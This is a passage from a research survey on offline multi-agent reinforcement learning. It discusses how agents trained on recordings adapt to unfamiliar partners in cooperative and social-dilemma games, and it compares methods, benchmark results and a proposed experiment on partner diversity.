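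Others have found that offline reinforcement learning often does worse than imitation, and Park, Frans and colleagues, in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, note that the reason is often unclear. One alternative to both is to train an agent inside a simulator learned from recordings. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports that this approach gave better results than offline reinforcement learning on unseen levels of seven Procgen games. In a social game, the simulator would also have to predict what the partners do.

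### When offline methods beat cloning

Cloning does not always perform best. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares three methods on cooperative teams that face new tasks: a clone, a method that uses CQL's penalty, and Oryx, which weights recorded actions by their estimated value, roughly as IQL does. All three use the same sequence model, and none receives a task label. The study trains them on 28 tasks from four environments and tests them on 34 others, many more crowded than the training tasks. In the warehouse environment, for instance, the training tasks have at most eight robots and the test tasks have 16 or 32.

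The table shows the scores on unseen tasks, with standard errors. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as the live-trained team that made recordings for the same task.

| | Warehouse | Foraging | Connector | SMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.587 ± 0.054 | 0.803 ± 0.026 | 0.852 ± 0.002 | 0.730 ± 0.012 |
| CQL | 0.620 ± 0.066 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.668 ± 0.018 | 0.890 ± 0.027 |
| Cloning | 0.415 ± 0.050 | 0.797 ± 0.030 | 0.775 ± 0.004 | 0.880 ± 0.010 |

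An offline reinforcement learning method has the highest score in every column, but the results don't fully support the study's conclusion that such methods consistently outperform cloning. The lead over cloning is clear in the warehouse and in Connector, where agents have to draw paths without blocking one another. In Foraging and SMAX, a simplified battle game, it is smaller than the standard errors. The best method also changes from one environment to the next, and CQL does much worse than cloning in Foraging and Connector. Oryx would be the best choice for a designer who had to pick one method in advance. It averages 0.752 across all the test tasks against 0.718 for cloning, though with three training runs per method, that difference is only about one standard error.

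The study suggests that its results differ from those of Mediratta and colleagues because they used only expert recordings. But they also tried mixed recordings, and cloning still did best. Their mixtures combined two versions of one player, though, whereas the 2026 recordings come from many points in a team's training. In the warehouse environment, recordings from the last third of training gave better scores on the training tasks than recordings from the first two thirds, but only marginally better scores on new tasks.

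Implementation choices may explain the results as much as the data do. In the 2026 study, each training step uses equal numbers of examples from every task. When each batch instead came from a single random task, test scores for Oryx and CQL fell by 37% on average, which is more than the difference between cloning and the better methods in most columns of the table. Balancing batches across partners would likewise make sense when their recordings are pooled. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* argues that inconsistent baselines and test procedures make progress in offline multi-agent learning hard to assess, so a ranking of four algorithms on one benchmark deserves some caution.

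The study's results on variety match those of Mediratta and colleagues. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied scores on unseen tasks by 1.3 in Foraging and 5.4 in the warehouse, with the other two environments in between. Extra recordings of the same warehouse tasks improved scores on those tasks but did little for new ones. Increasing model size helped with new tasks, up to about six million parameters in the warehouse and up to smaller sizes elsewhere.

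One policy could also behave quite differently in different tasks, without being told which task it was in. In a warehouse with two robots, it sent them quickly around the shelves to search. In a test warehouse with 32 robots, where a collision ends the episode, it moved robots that had finished their work into a corner. But all the robots ran the same policy and shared one reward, so none of them had to infer another's goals. SMAX has opponents, but the same kind of scripted program controls them in every task. The study shows that offline learners can adapt to new maps and team sizes, but it doesn't show how they would deal with unfamiliar partners.

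### How much of the loss is social?

A theorem in the 2026 study offers a way to divide up the loss. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the policy falls short of the best possible return on any training task, and let $d$ be the distance from the test task to the nearest training task, measured by how much their rewards and dynamics differ. Then the policy's shortfall on the test task is at most

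$$\varepsilon + 2Ld,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly any policy's return can change with distance. The first term comes from failing to learn the training tasks and the second from the change of task. Like the bound from Ghosh and colleagues, this one assumes smoothness, and the study warns that the assumption may fail when tasks differ abruptly.

In *Molten Pot*, an agent's shortfall in the training scenarios would roughly correspond to the first term. Results on Procgen suggest this term could matter a great deal, since methods there differed more in how well they learned the training levels than in how much their performance dropped on new ones.

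The drop in score from training partners to new partners combines the difficulty of dealing with strangers, which any agent would face, with the limits of learning from recordings. The Procgen results can't separate the two, since nobody knows how large a change of level is equivalent to a given change of partner. A better comparison would be an agent that practises live with the training partners and then meets the same held-out partners with its weights fixed. Suppose its score fell from 0.9 to 0.6 while an offline agent's fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Of the offline agent's 0.5 loss, 0.3 would match the loss of the agent with live practice.

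The remaining 0.2 would come from learning offline, but it may still be partly social, because only the live agent could test how its training partners react.

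## Can an agent work out during play what kind of partner it has?

The main proposed remedy for partner shift is to give the policy a memory, so that it can observe its partner early in an episode and adjust. In Clean Up, an agent with a memory would need only enough experience to connect a shortage of apples with a need to clean, not recordings of the particular free-riders it meets.

The agent usually has to watch its partner for some time, because different policies can look identical over a single step. This observation is the starting point for *TransAM* (2025), a method for modelling other agents.

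### Explicit estimates and in-context adaptation

Some methods estimate the partner's type explicitly. In the simplest version, the agent has a list of types and keeps a probability for each. After every action $b_t$ that it sees the partner take, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid h_t, b_t)\;\propto\;P(k \mid h_t)\,g_k(b_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and $g_k(b_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that a partner of type $k$ would act this way. The policy then receives the probabilities as an extra input. Other methods predict the partner's behaviour without naming a type. *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an offline method in which a network predicts the opponent's next move and then uses that prediction to choose the agent's own action.

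In-context adaptation uses a sequence model without a separate estimate of the partner's type. The model trains on recorded games with many partners, and its input at each step, called the context, is a stretch of recent play. If the recorded player treated generous partners and free-riders differently, the model must infer from the context which kind is present to predict that player's actions well.

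*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) argues for the in-context approach on the grounds that an explicit model may restrict the kinds of opponent an agent can handle. However, the agent's ability to model opponents then depends on the length of its context, and longer contexts require larger models and more training. An explicit estimate also has the advantage that a designer can inspect it.

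### Tit-for-tat or unconditional defector?

The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows what inference can and can't do. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 to 0 if only one player defects. Suppose the agent believes that its partner is equally likely to be tit-for-tat or an unconditional defector, and that either kind plays the wrong move one time in ten. If the partner defects in the first round, then

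$$P(\text{defector}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

How much the agent learns from the second round depends on what it did in the first. If it cooperated, tit-for-tat will probably cooperate now and the defector will probably defect. Another defection would raise the agent's belief that its partner is the defector to 0.99, and cooperation would bring it back down to 0.5. But if the agent opened with defection, tit-for-tat copies it and defects with probability 0.9, the same as the defector. The belief then stays at 0.9 whatever the partner does, and the agent learns nothing from later rounds as long as it keeps defecting.

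Now suppose the partner is of neither type. It defects in the first round, then copies the agent's previous move without error. An agent that defects in every round earns 1 point each time, or 10 in total. It could have earned 29 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which gives 0 points in the first round, 3 in each of the next eight and 5 in the last.

Better planning would not help this agent. Working backwards from the last round shows that, given its beliefs, it is right to keep defecting. Cooperating once to see how the partner responds would lose it an average of 1.1 points in that round and gain it only about 0.9 later. Before the game starts, the same calculation favours opening with cooperation, but only by about 0.1 points. The opening move makes a great difference with the unfamiliar partner, where an agent that opens with cooperation and then plans perfectly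 from the same beliefs earns 27 points.

The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its list of types omits its partner's type. The rule divides all the probability among the listed types, so the agent has to treat any partner as one of them. If the list had included this third type with equal probability, the first defection would have left it as likely as the defector, and a test would have been well worthwhile. A sequence model has no explicit list, but the partners in its training data limit it in a similar way.

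The recordings may also contain no useful tests of a partner. If the recorded player knew its partners in advance, it would never defect and then cooperate just to see how they respond. The recordings then give a model that copies this player no examples of testing, and give a model that estimates the value of actions no data on the value of a test.

### Learning to respond to recorded opponents

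Before the cooking benchmark, members of the same research group had studied this problem in competitive games. In *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed TAO (Transformer Against Opponent). Its training data contain games against several fixed opponents. In each game, the recorded player uses approximately the best response to that opponent, usually with some random noise.

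TAO first trains an encoder, a network that turns a stretch of the opponent's play into a list of numbers. These numbers must help another network predict what the same opponent does in a different game. They must also be similar across games by the same opponent and differ between opponents, so the training data need labels that identify the opponent. A separate network then learns to predict the recorded player's actions from the encoder's output and the player's own history. During the test, the encoder reads the opponent's most recent episodes, so TAO adapts through its context while using an explicit description of the opponent.

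Jing and colleagues tested TAO in a two-player soccer game and a three-player game called Particleworld Adversary. Each game had eight opponent policies, five in the recordings and three held out. The opponent switched policy every 50 episodes without warning. The table gives average returns for two ways of dividing the same eight opponents. It also includes LIAM, which learns by reconstructing information about the opponent, and Prompt-DT, a version of the Decision Transformer that adapts using only the agent's own play.

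| Game and split | Opponents | TAO | LIAM | Prompt-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer, 1 | Recorded | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| | New | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Soccer, 2 | Recorded | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| | New | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Adversary, 1 | Recorded | 105.6 | 83.6 | 66.9 |
| | New | 109.5 | 60.5 | −10.1 |
| Adversary, 2 | Recorded | 33.5 | 33.5 | 22.5 |
| | New | 39.2 | 17.1 | 25.0 |

In all four cases, TAO earned higher returns against new opponents than against recorded ones. The new opponents may have been easier to beat, since these returns are not on a common scale. The comparison between methods is better evidence. In the second Adversary split, TAO and LIAM did equally well against recorded opponents, but TAO earned more than twice as much as LIAM against new ones.

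These results come from favourable conditions. TAO takes the opponent's own observations, actions and rewards as input, whereas a Melting Pot agent sees only what is inside its window. *TransAM* criticises earlier methods for relying on such information. TAO's memory also spans several episodes. The opponents are always rivals, so the agent never has to find out whether they are willing to cooperate.

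Jing and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, TAO is equivalent to posterior sampling, in which an agent picks a type at random according to its current beliefs and plays the best response to that type. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, an agent with a belief of 0.9 in a defector would act as though it faced tit-for-tat one time in ten. By cooperating, it would discover that its partner reciprocates and so escape its trap. However, the proof that TAO comes to recognise its opponent applies only to opponents in the recordings. For new opponents, the only evidence is experimental.

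In *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, Jing, Liu and colleagues later combined a model that learns best responses with one that imitates the opponent, and added a search at decision time.

### Adaptation to unfamiliar cooks

Results on ICRL4AHT, a cooking benchmark that Jing and colleagues published in 2026, were much less encouraging. The benchmark uses OvercookedV2, in which two cooks each see only a 5-by-5 window of squares, the recipe changes after every successful delivery, and wrong deliveries lose points.

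To make the recordings, Jing and colleagues trained a PPO agent from scratch with each of 80 fixed partners and recorded the whole learning process. This gave about 1.2 billion steps, which they reduced to 150 million by keeping the runs that ended well and improved most. The 80 partners had all learned by reinforcement learning, while the held-out partners were hand-written programs from four families with five variants each. The families range in ability from one that contributes little without help to one that can do nearly everything alone. On average, these programs chose a different action from the training partners in more than half of the sampled situations.

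They tested two main methods, Algorithm Distillation (AD) and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). AD learns to predict the PPO agent's next action from a stretch of that agent's learning history. The hope is that AD will also learn how the agent improves, and improve in the same way with a new partner. DPT sees a sample of play with a partner and learns to predict what the fully trained PPO agent would do. Each test lasted 100 episodes with the same partner, so both methods had plenty of time to adapt.

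The table shows average returns with the held-out partners in the six kitchens from the recordings.

| Kitchen | AD | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coord simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Coord ring | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Test simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| Test wide | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| Demo simple | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Demo wide | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that these methods often do worse than random play, but in familiar kitchens they did so on average only in Test wide. The agents lost points there even with the most capable partners, apparently by delivering the wrong dishes. Across all six kitchens, AD averaged 8.1, DPT 7.4 and random play 7.4. In two new kitchens, where the layout changed as well as the partner, AD averaged 2.6 and DPT 6.9, both below the 8.0 for random play.

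Most of these averages reflect the partner more than the agent. In the two Coord kitchens, Test simple and Demo simple, AD and DPT scored exactly 40 with the most capable partners, and random play scored between 35 and 40. With the two least capable families, AD and DPT scored zero in both kitchens. The capable partners evidently did the cooking themselves, and the agents helped mainly by not obstructing them. An agent that recognised a less capable partner might have taken over more of the work, but neither method did so successfully.

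The clearest sign of failed adaptation is that returns did not rise with experience. The difference between the first 20 episodes and the last 20 was small on average. Jing and colleagues tried several possible remedies:

- Showing the agent its partner's actions raised AD's average in Test wide from −7.9 to −3.6 and DPT's from −15.9 to −11.8, still worse than random play. In Demo wide it made little difference.
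- Lengthening the context from 500 steps to as many as 10,000 helped in some kitchens, but not enough to change the overall result.
- Larger models and a different kind of memory brought only modest gains.

The agents also played with held-out partners that had learned by reinforcement learning, as the partners in the recordings had. Returns were somewhat higher, but the agents still improved little from one episode to the next, so they had trouble adapting even to partners fairly similar to the ones they knew.

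The recordings may be part of the problem. Each PPO agent started out unable to cook, so its history mixes adjustment to a partner with learning to cook, which accounts for much of the improvement. With the standard context, a model trained on these histories also processes only about five of a history's 146 episodes at a time, during which the PPO agent may have improved very little. The poor results with longer contexts suggest that the short context isn't the whole explanation. A more direct test would use recordings of a player that already cooks well with some partners and is getting used to another.

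The lack of tests in the data is a more obvious problem for DPT, because it learns to predict the actions of an agent that has finished training with its partner and no longer needs to find out anything about that partner.

### Does it help to train on reward?

AD and DPT learn to predict actions and never directly maximise reward. In *Yes, Q-Learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this limits such methods' performance. They kept AD's type of sequence model but trained it to estimate the value of actions, then compared the two approaches on more than 150 datasets from single-agent tasks. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible goal on a grid while seeing only its own position. The test goals were not in the training data.

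Training on reward improved performance by about 30% on average. In the grid tasks, the gain over AD was 28.8% with CQL's penalty, 23.7% with a version of IQL, and 16.6% with ordinary Q-learning. The advantage was especially large with recordings from early in training, when play was still poor. AD was competitive when the recordings came from the last part of training and covered many goals.

Another experiment in the same study resembles a change of partner more closely. Tarasov and colleagues recorded play in two versions of a grid with different controls, for example with the directions reversed in one. They then tested the agents in a grid where each half used the controls from a different version. The value-based methods still did better than AD, but all methods did worse than in a grid with one set of controls. CQL and IQL also lost their advantage over ordinary Q-learning. An agent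 whose partner switches between eating and cleaning faces a similar problem, because the same action starts to have different consequences partway through an episode.

In competitive games, methods like TAO have a related weakness. They assume that the recorded player responded well to each opponent, and they struggle if it didn't. In *Offline Opponent Modeling with Truncated Q-driven Instant Policy Refinement*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) use estimated action values to correct the policy's choices, and report that this improves several methods trained on imperfect recordings.

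But training on reward made almost no difference in ICRL4AHT. Jing and colleagues adapted a method called AMAGO to maximise return on the same recordings. It averaged 8.3 in the familiar kitchens, compared with 8.1 for AD. In the new kitchens it averaged 3.4, which was below random play. Its returns did not rise noticeably over a sequence of episodes either.

One likely reason for the difference is that an invisible goal does not move. An agent that visits a square finds out whether the goal is there, and recordings of a beginner wandering around the grid contain many such visits. A partner's behaviour can depend on what the agent does, so useful evidence may appear only after an action that the recorded player had no reason to take. Still, this is a single comparison in one cooking game, and AMAGO differs from AD in more than its objective. In kitchens where the partner largely determines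 the score, a better objective also has little room to raise it.

### What agents learn from live practice

In *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, Pedersen and Crandall (2026) provide evidence that exploration during training affects whether an agent learns to adapt. At each step, their agent picks one of several ready-made strategies, such as always defecting or punishing partners who defect, rather than an individual move. Pedersen and Crandall call the training offline because it ends before the agent meets its test partners, but the agent learns from live games, not fixed recordings.

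They compared two ways of exploring. The conventional one, epsilon-greedy, mostly picks the strategy that looks best and occasionally picks one at random. Their alternative picks strategies at random in a first phase and trains a model on the results. It then follows that model in a second phase and trains a final model on what happened. They scored each agent separately with cooperative and uncooperative partners and took the lower score, so an agent could not score well by suiting only one kind of partner.

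Agents that began with random exploration averaged 0.418 across three mixed-motive games, while epsilon-greedy agents averaged 0.188. In one of the games, hunters can catch a hare alone or cooperate to catch a more valuable stag. Of the 90 epsilon-greedy models, 41 always went for the hare and 49 for the stag, regardless of their partners. These models had the same network and training scenarios as the more adaptive agents. If a recorded player had settled on one strategy, an offline learner would likewise lack evidence about the alternatives.

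Giving agents explicit information about their partner helped less. Pedersen and Crandall gave some agents a running check on whether the assumptions behind each strategy still held, such as whether the partner was cooperating. Adding these checks to the ordinary inputs raised the average score from 0.284 to 0.341.

The partners in Pedersen and Crandall's Prisoner's Dilemma were fairly familiar, however. In training, they chose among unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation and a strategy similar to tit-for-tat. In the test, the agent played an unconditional defector, a tit-for-tat player and a copy of itself. Random exploration is also much easier with a handful of strategies than with long sequences of individual moves, and Pedersen and Crandall warn against extending their results to such sequences.

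*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence here for explicit estimates. Its method, PIP, handles partners that move out of view. One network estimates where the partner is and where it will go, while another predicts its next few actions and its longer-term habits. The policy receives a summary of these estimates. PIP uses recordings to build simulated partners, but the policy then trains online by playing with them.

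In a cooperative burrito-making game with 12 held-out partners, PIP earned 249.0 in an open kitchen and 125.8 in a ring-shaped one, compared with 165.5 and 77.3 for the next best method. In a kitchen that forces the players to cooperate, its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was too small to be meaningful. PIP also did best with three of Melting Pot's own bots in a two-player version of a mining game. In a study with 66 people, participants earned the most with PIP and ranked it first more often than either alternative.

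Yang and colleagues also removed the belief summary from the trained policy without changing anything else. Returns fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view, which is good evidence that the agent was using its beliefs. The beliefs helped much more when the simulated training partners were better. In the open kitchen, adding them to a basic partner simulator raised the return from 163.3 to 183.1, while adding them to PIP's improved simulator raised it from 181.6 to 249.0.

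An offline version of PIP could train the same belief networks if its recordings included the partner's position and actions. But it would have to learn to act on those beliefs without the live practice that PIP's policy had.

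## Would recordings of more varied partners help?

PIP benefited from better practice partners, and an offline agent might likewise benefit from better-chosen recorded partners. The usual argument is that the more varied these partners are, the more likely a new partner is to resemble some of them.

More variety can mean more episodes with the same partners, more partners or more kinds of behaviour. Suppose 5% of the partners an agent might meet behave in a certain way, and the recordings contain $n$ partners drawn at random from the same population. The chance that none of them behaves this way is $0.95^n$, which is 54% for 12 partners and 16% for 36. Recording more episodes with the same 12 partners leaves that chance at 54%. If the designers' method of making partners never produces this behaviour, adding more partners made by that method doesn't help either.

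In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent would have learned nothing new from more games against unconditional cooperators and defectors, or from more partners of those two kinds. It could have learned something from a new kind of partner. Suppose some of the recorded partners play tit-for-tat and the rest are split evenly between cooperators and defectors. With the returns from that example, defecting once as a test beats always defecting if more than one partner in 18 plays tit-for-tat. If the new partners play grim trigger instead, the test is never worthwhile. The cooperative policy then beats always defecting only if more than about a third of the partners play grim trigger.

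### Live practice with a pool of partners

Most of the evidence that varied partners help comes from live practice. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play and tested it in Overcooked. The method first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, varying only their random starting points, so that they can settle on different conventions. It saves a copy of each agent at three levels of skill: before training, halfway to its final reward and at the end. A new agent then practises with all 96 copies, whose weights stay fixed.

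This agent did better with held-out partners than agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of human play. In a study with 114 people, it also achieved the highest team scores, and participants preferred it to the alternatives. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per episode, across five kitchens, when Strouse and colleagues changed the practice pool.

| Practice pool | With an imitation of a person | With other self-play agents | With untrained agents |
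|---|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Three skill levels, four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained partners only, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled partners more than halved the score with the imitation of a person, but this also cut the pool from 96 policies to 32, so the change in skill may not explain the whole drop. The second and fourth rows are a cleaner comparison because both pools contain 32 fully trained partners. Between those rows, varying the network design raised the score from 4.7 to 7.0. The score of 8.6 with untrained agents is weaker evidence of generalisation, since a third of the practice pool was also untrained.

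A large pool can still lack an important kind of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. Every self-play partner learns to cook onion soup, so training more of them doesn't add any that cook tomato soup. When the Fictitious Co-Play agent meets a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes, it ruins that person's soup.

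*PopGen* (2026) describes similar failures with held-out partners who do only part of the work. With a partner who fills the pot but doesn't start it, a self-play agent fetched about 22 dishes per episode but served no soup, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent served none either. *PopGen*'s proposed method adapted better to partners who only serve, putting about five onions per episode in the pot for them, but it still served fewer than one soup per episode with the partner who only fills the pot.

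### Partners with different social preferences

Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tried to create varied partners for mixed-motive games. They trained each partner $i$ on a modified reward,

$$\tilde r_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i,$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other players. A partner with an angle $\theta_i$ of 0° cares only about itself, and one with 90° only about others. A negative angle makes it gain from others' losses. In three two-player games, the partners had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. A five-player game about eating mushrooms added a partner with 90°.

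A new agent, trained only on its own reward, practised with these partners and then played Melting Pot's held-out scenarios. Madhushani and colleagues compared it with agents that had practised with purely selfish partners. They also tried adding earlier versions of the partners to each pool, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The table gives the scores on Melting Pot's scale.

| Game | Varied preferences | Varied preferences and skill | Selfish | Selfish, varied skill |
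|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 |

Varied preferences taught agents to adapt in two of the games. In Stag Hunt, they tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, where the worst outcome comes when both players defect, they tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. But varied preferences gave the highest score only in Stag Hunt. Madhushani and colleagues suggest that selfish practice partners prepared agents better for Chicken because most of its test partners tend to defect.

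In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partners differed in how much they cooperated, but none reacted to what the agent did. The best response to all of them was to defect, as in the ten-round example, and the agents learned to defect against everyone. Varying how much partners care about others therefore did not produce the missing kind of partner, one that reacts to the agent's actions.

The same game also shows that the smaller differences in the table mean little. All four agents there always defected, yet their scores ranged from 0.702 to 0.783, and Madhushani and colleagues could not explain why. The lead of 0.02 in Stag Hunt is much smaller than that spread. Varied skill raised both scores considerably in the mushroom game, but it lowered the score in five of the six comparisons in the other games.

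### When extra recordings make an agent worse

In offline learning, adding varied recordings can lower performance. Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a set of experiments called MOOD, in which a single agent controls a simulated body. They recorded agents learning different tasks with the same body, such as standing, walking and running, then pooled the recordings and recalculated all the rewards for one target task. The pool included all the recordings made for that task, so the agent lost no information.

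Each total in the table is the sum of average scores for four bodies, where a score of 100 for a body matches the best recorded episode. AWAC, like IQL, copies recorded actions but favours those with high estimated values. TD3+BC combines value estimates with behavioural cloning.

| Method | Target task only, small networks | Pooled tasks, small networks | Pooled tasks, large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
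| IQL | 360.3 | 284.8 | 373.0 |
| AWAC | 355.5 | 276.4 | 355.9 |
| TD3+BC | 326.7 | 276.2 | 370.2 |

With small networks, pooling lowered the scores by 21%, 22% and 15%. The drop was largest for the humanoid body, where IQL fell from 74.8 to 26.1. Cetin and colleagues considered several explanations, including excessive caution about unrecorded actions and errors in the value estimates. Fixes for these problems helped only slightly or inconsistently, but larger networks recovered the loss. A small network may use much of its capacity on running when the task is only to stand. However, the last column compares large networks with small ones, so it doesn't show that the extra recordings themselves helped.

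Pooling recordings of different partners creates a further problem that larger networks can't solve. In MOOD, the body obeys the same physics in every recording, but in a social game the same action can have different results with different partners. In the Stag Hunt that Madhushani and colleagues used, hunting stag gives a reward of 4 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it defects, while hunting hare always gives 2. An agent trained on recordings of cooperators will hunt stag and get 4 with them. Suppose we add recordings of defectors until they make up 60% of the pool. For a model that can't tell partners apart, the expected reward for stag is now only $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, so it hunts hare with everyone, and its reward with cooperators falls from 4 to 2.

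A larger network with the same inputs would learn the same average. A model that remembers how its partner has behaved could hunt stag with cooperators and hare with defectors, earning an average of $0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 2 = 2.8$ once it had identified each partner's type. Varied recordings contain more information, but a small model may lack the capacity to use it, and a model that can't distinguish partners averages over them. The agents in both live-practice studies had a memory, and the evidence from those studies that variety helps is therefore compatible with the losses in MOOD.

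In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, greater variety improved scores on unseen warehouse tasks, but scores on the training tasks gradually fell as their number rose from one to eight. The study attributes this fall to limited model capacity. Model design can also matter when agents learn through live practice. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that an earlier attempt to combine varied partners with varied kitchens did poorly with standard models. Its own agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. This agent scored higher than all the alternatives in a study with 73 people. Removing the prediction task lowered its scores with other agents.

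### Does the quality of the mixture matter?

Martinez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*, varied the mixture of recordings directly. Their method, CASTLE, learns from recordings to predict the short-term consequences of each possible action. It then uses these predictions to guide agents that continue learning through live play. They tested it on three small games:

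- In Tag, three agents chase a faster one.
- In Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding.
- In Adversary, two agents head for a target landmark while a third tries to work out which one it is.

| Recordings used | Tag | Spread | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other two games only | 72.4 | 84.7 | 105.2 |
| Plus random play from the target game | 72.2 | 81.5 | 103.4 |
| Plus random and intermediate play from the target game | 88.7 | 92.6 | 105.8 |
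| Best competing method | 78.1 | 86.1 | 105.5 |

Adding random play from the target game didn't help, while adding more competent play helped a lot in Tag and Spread. Without any recordings from the target game, CASTLE didn't beat the best competing method in any of the three games. These results suggest that relevant, competent play matters more than variety alone, but they are weak evidence about unfamiliar partners, because the experiment held out games rather than partners and the agents kept learning during play.

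CASTLE also had evidence that an ordinary offline learner lacks. Martinez and colleagues restarted the simulator from recorded situations, tried every available action and let partners from the recorded population respond. This shows how partners respond to actions missing from the recordings, but it requires a simulator and working copies of the partners.

Research on cooperative teams also suggests that more variety isn't always better. In *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2026) used a StarCraft battle game to build five datasets with the same average return but different spreads around it. Two offline algorithms did best with an intermediate spread. In a separate experiment, datasets with higher average returns produced better agents.

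They also compared published datasets by the proportion of recorded steps that showed a new combination of game state and team action. Across three collections, higher proportions went with slightly worse results for the two algorithms tested on all of them (correlations of −0.21 and −0.32). Within one of the collections, the correlations for the same algorithms were positive, at 0.41 and 0.19. The collections also differ in size and in how they represent the game, so these figures don't show that variety itself does harm. The measure also doesn't count kinds of partner, so a single partner that moves at random could produce more new combinations than ten partners with distinct habits.

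Most algorithms also did worse when high-return episodes were rare in the data. If only a few of the recorded partners in a mixed pool reciprocate, an algorithm might likewise fail to learn from the few games in which cooperation led to high returns.

The value of extra episodes also depends on what they contain. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) compared datasets of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 examples and found that size mattered more when the data covered more situations and actions.

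### An experiment with the number of episodes fixed

To find out which form of variety helps, an experimenter could keep the total number of episodes fixed and vary the partners. Each condition in this example has 4,800 episodes:

| | One kind of behaviour | Four kinds of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 partners, 1,200 episodes each | Condition A | Condition B |
| 48 partners, 100 episodes each | Condition C | Condition D |

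Comparing A with C would show the effect of more individuals, and comparing A with B would show the effect of more kinds. In Clean Up, the four kinds could be altruists, free-riders, turn-takers and reciprocators. The experimenter would repeat A and C with each kind, so that the result didn't depend on which kind was chosen. The recorded player should have the same skill in every condition and no advance knowledge of its partners. Otherwise, the confounding described earlier could recur.

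Every trained agent would then meet the same held-out partners. Some would be new individuals of the four kinds, and others would be of a fifth kind, such as players who clean only when the river is badly polluted. The experimenter should also train small and large models, each with and without memory. If the losses occur because agents learn an average response without distinguishing between partners, training on more kinds of partner should help models with memory more than those without.

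With 48 partners, 100 episodes may be too few to learn how to respond to each one. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found a similar trade-off when estimating partners' abilities from recordings. A moderate diversity requirement gave the best estimates, because a stricter one discarded too many informative recordings. The experiment should therefore include intermediate numbers of partners.

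No published study appears to have run this experiment. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) come closest in *CooT*. They created partners with hidden preferences for certain events in Overcooked and a football game, and trained a sequence model on recordings of each partner playing with its best response. With unseen partners, the model did better than agents trained by live practice with a pool of partners. They also varied the number of partners from 12 to 36 and the number of recordings per partner from 150 to 250, but they did not hold the total number of recordings fixed or vary the kinds of partner separately.

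Their test partners also came from the same process as their training partners. This may partly explain why their model, which builds on DPT, adapted when DPT itself had failed to adapt to the hand-written cooks in ICRL4AHT.

*Molten Pot* probably has too few scenarios per substrate for the conditions with 48 partners, so researchers would first have to train more background players.

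## Does cooperation transfer as well as competition?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can protect itself against any opponent, even one it has never met. Cooperation offers no such protection, because an agent can't cooperate well without some idea of what its partner will do. In theory, then, competitive skill should transfer to unfamiliar players better than cooperative skill. The experiments test this only indirectly, and not all of them support it.

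### What an agent can guarantee against a stranger

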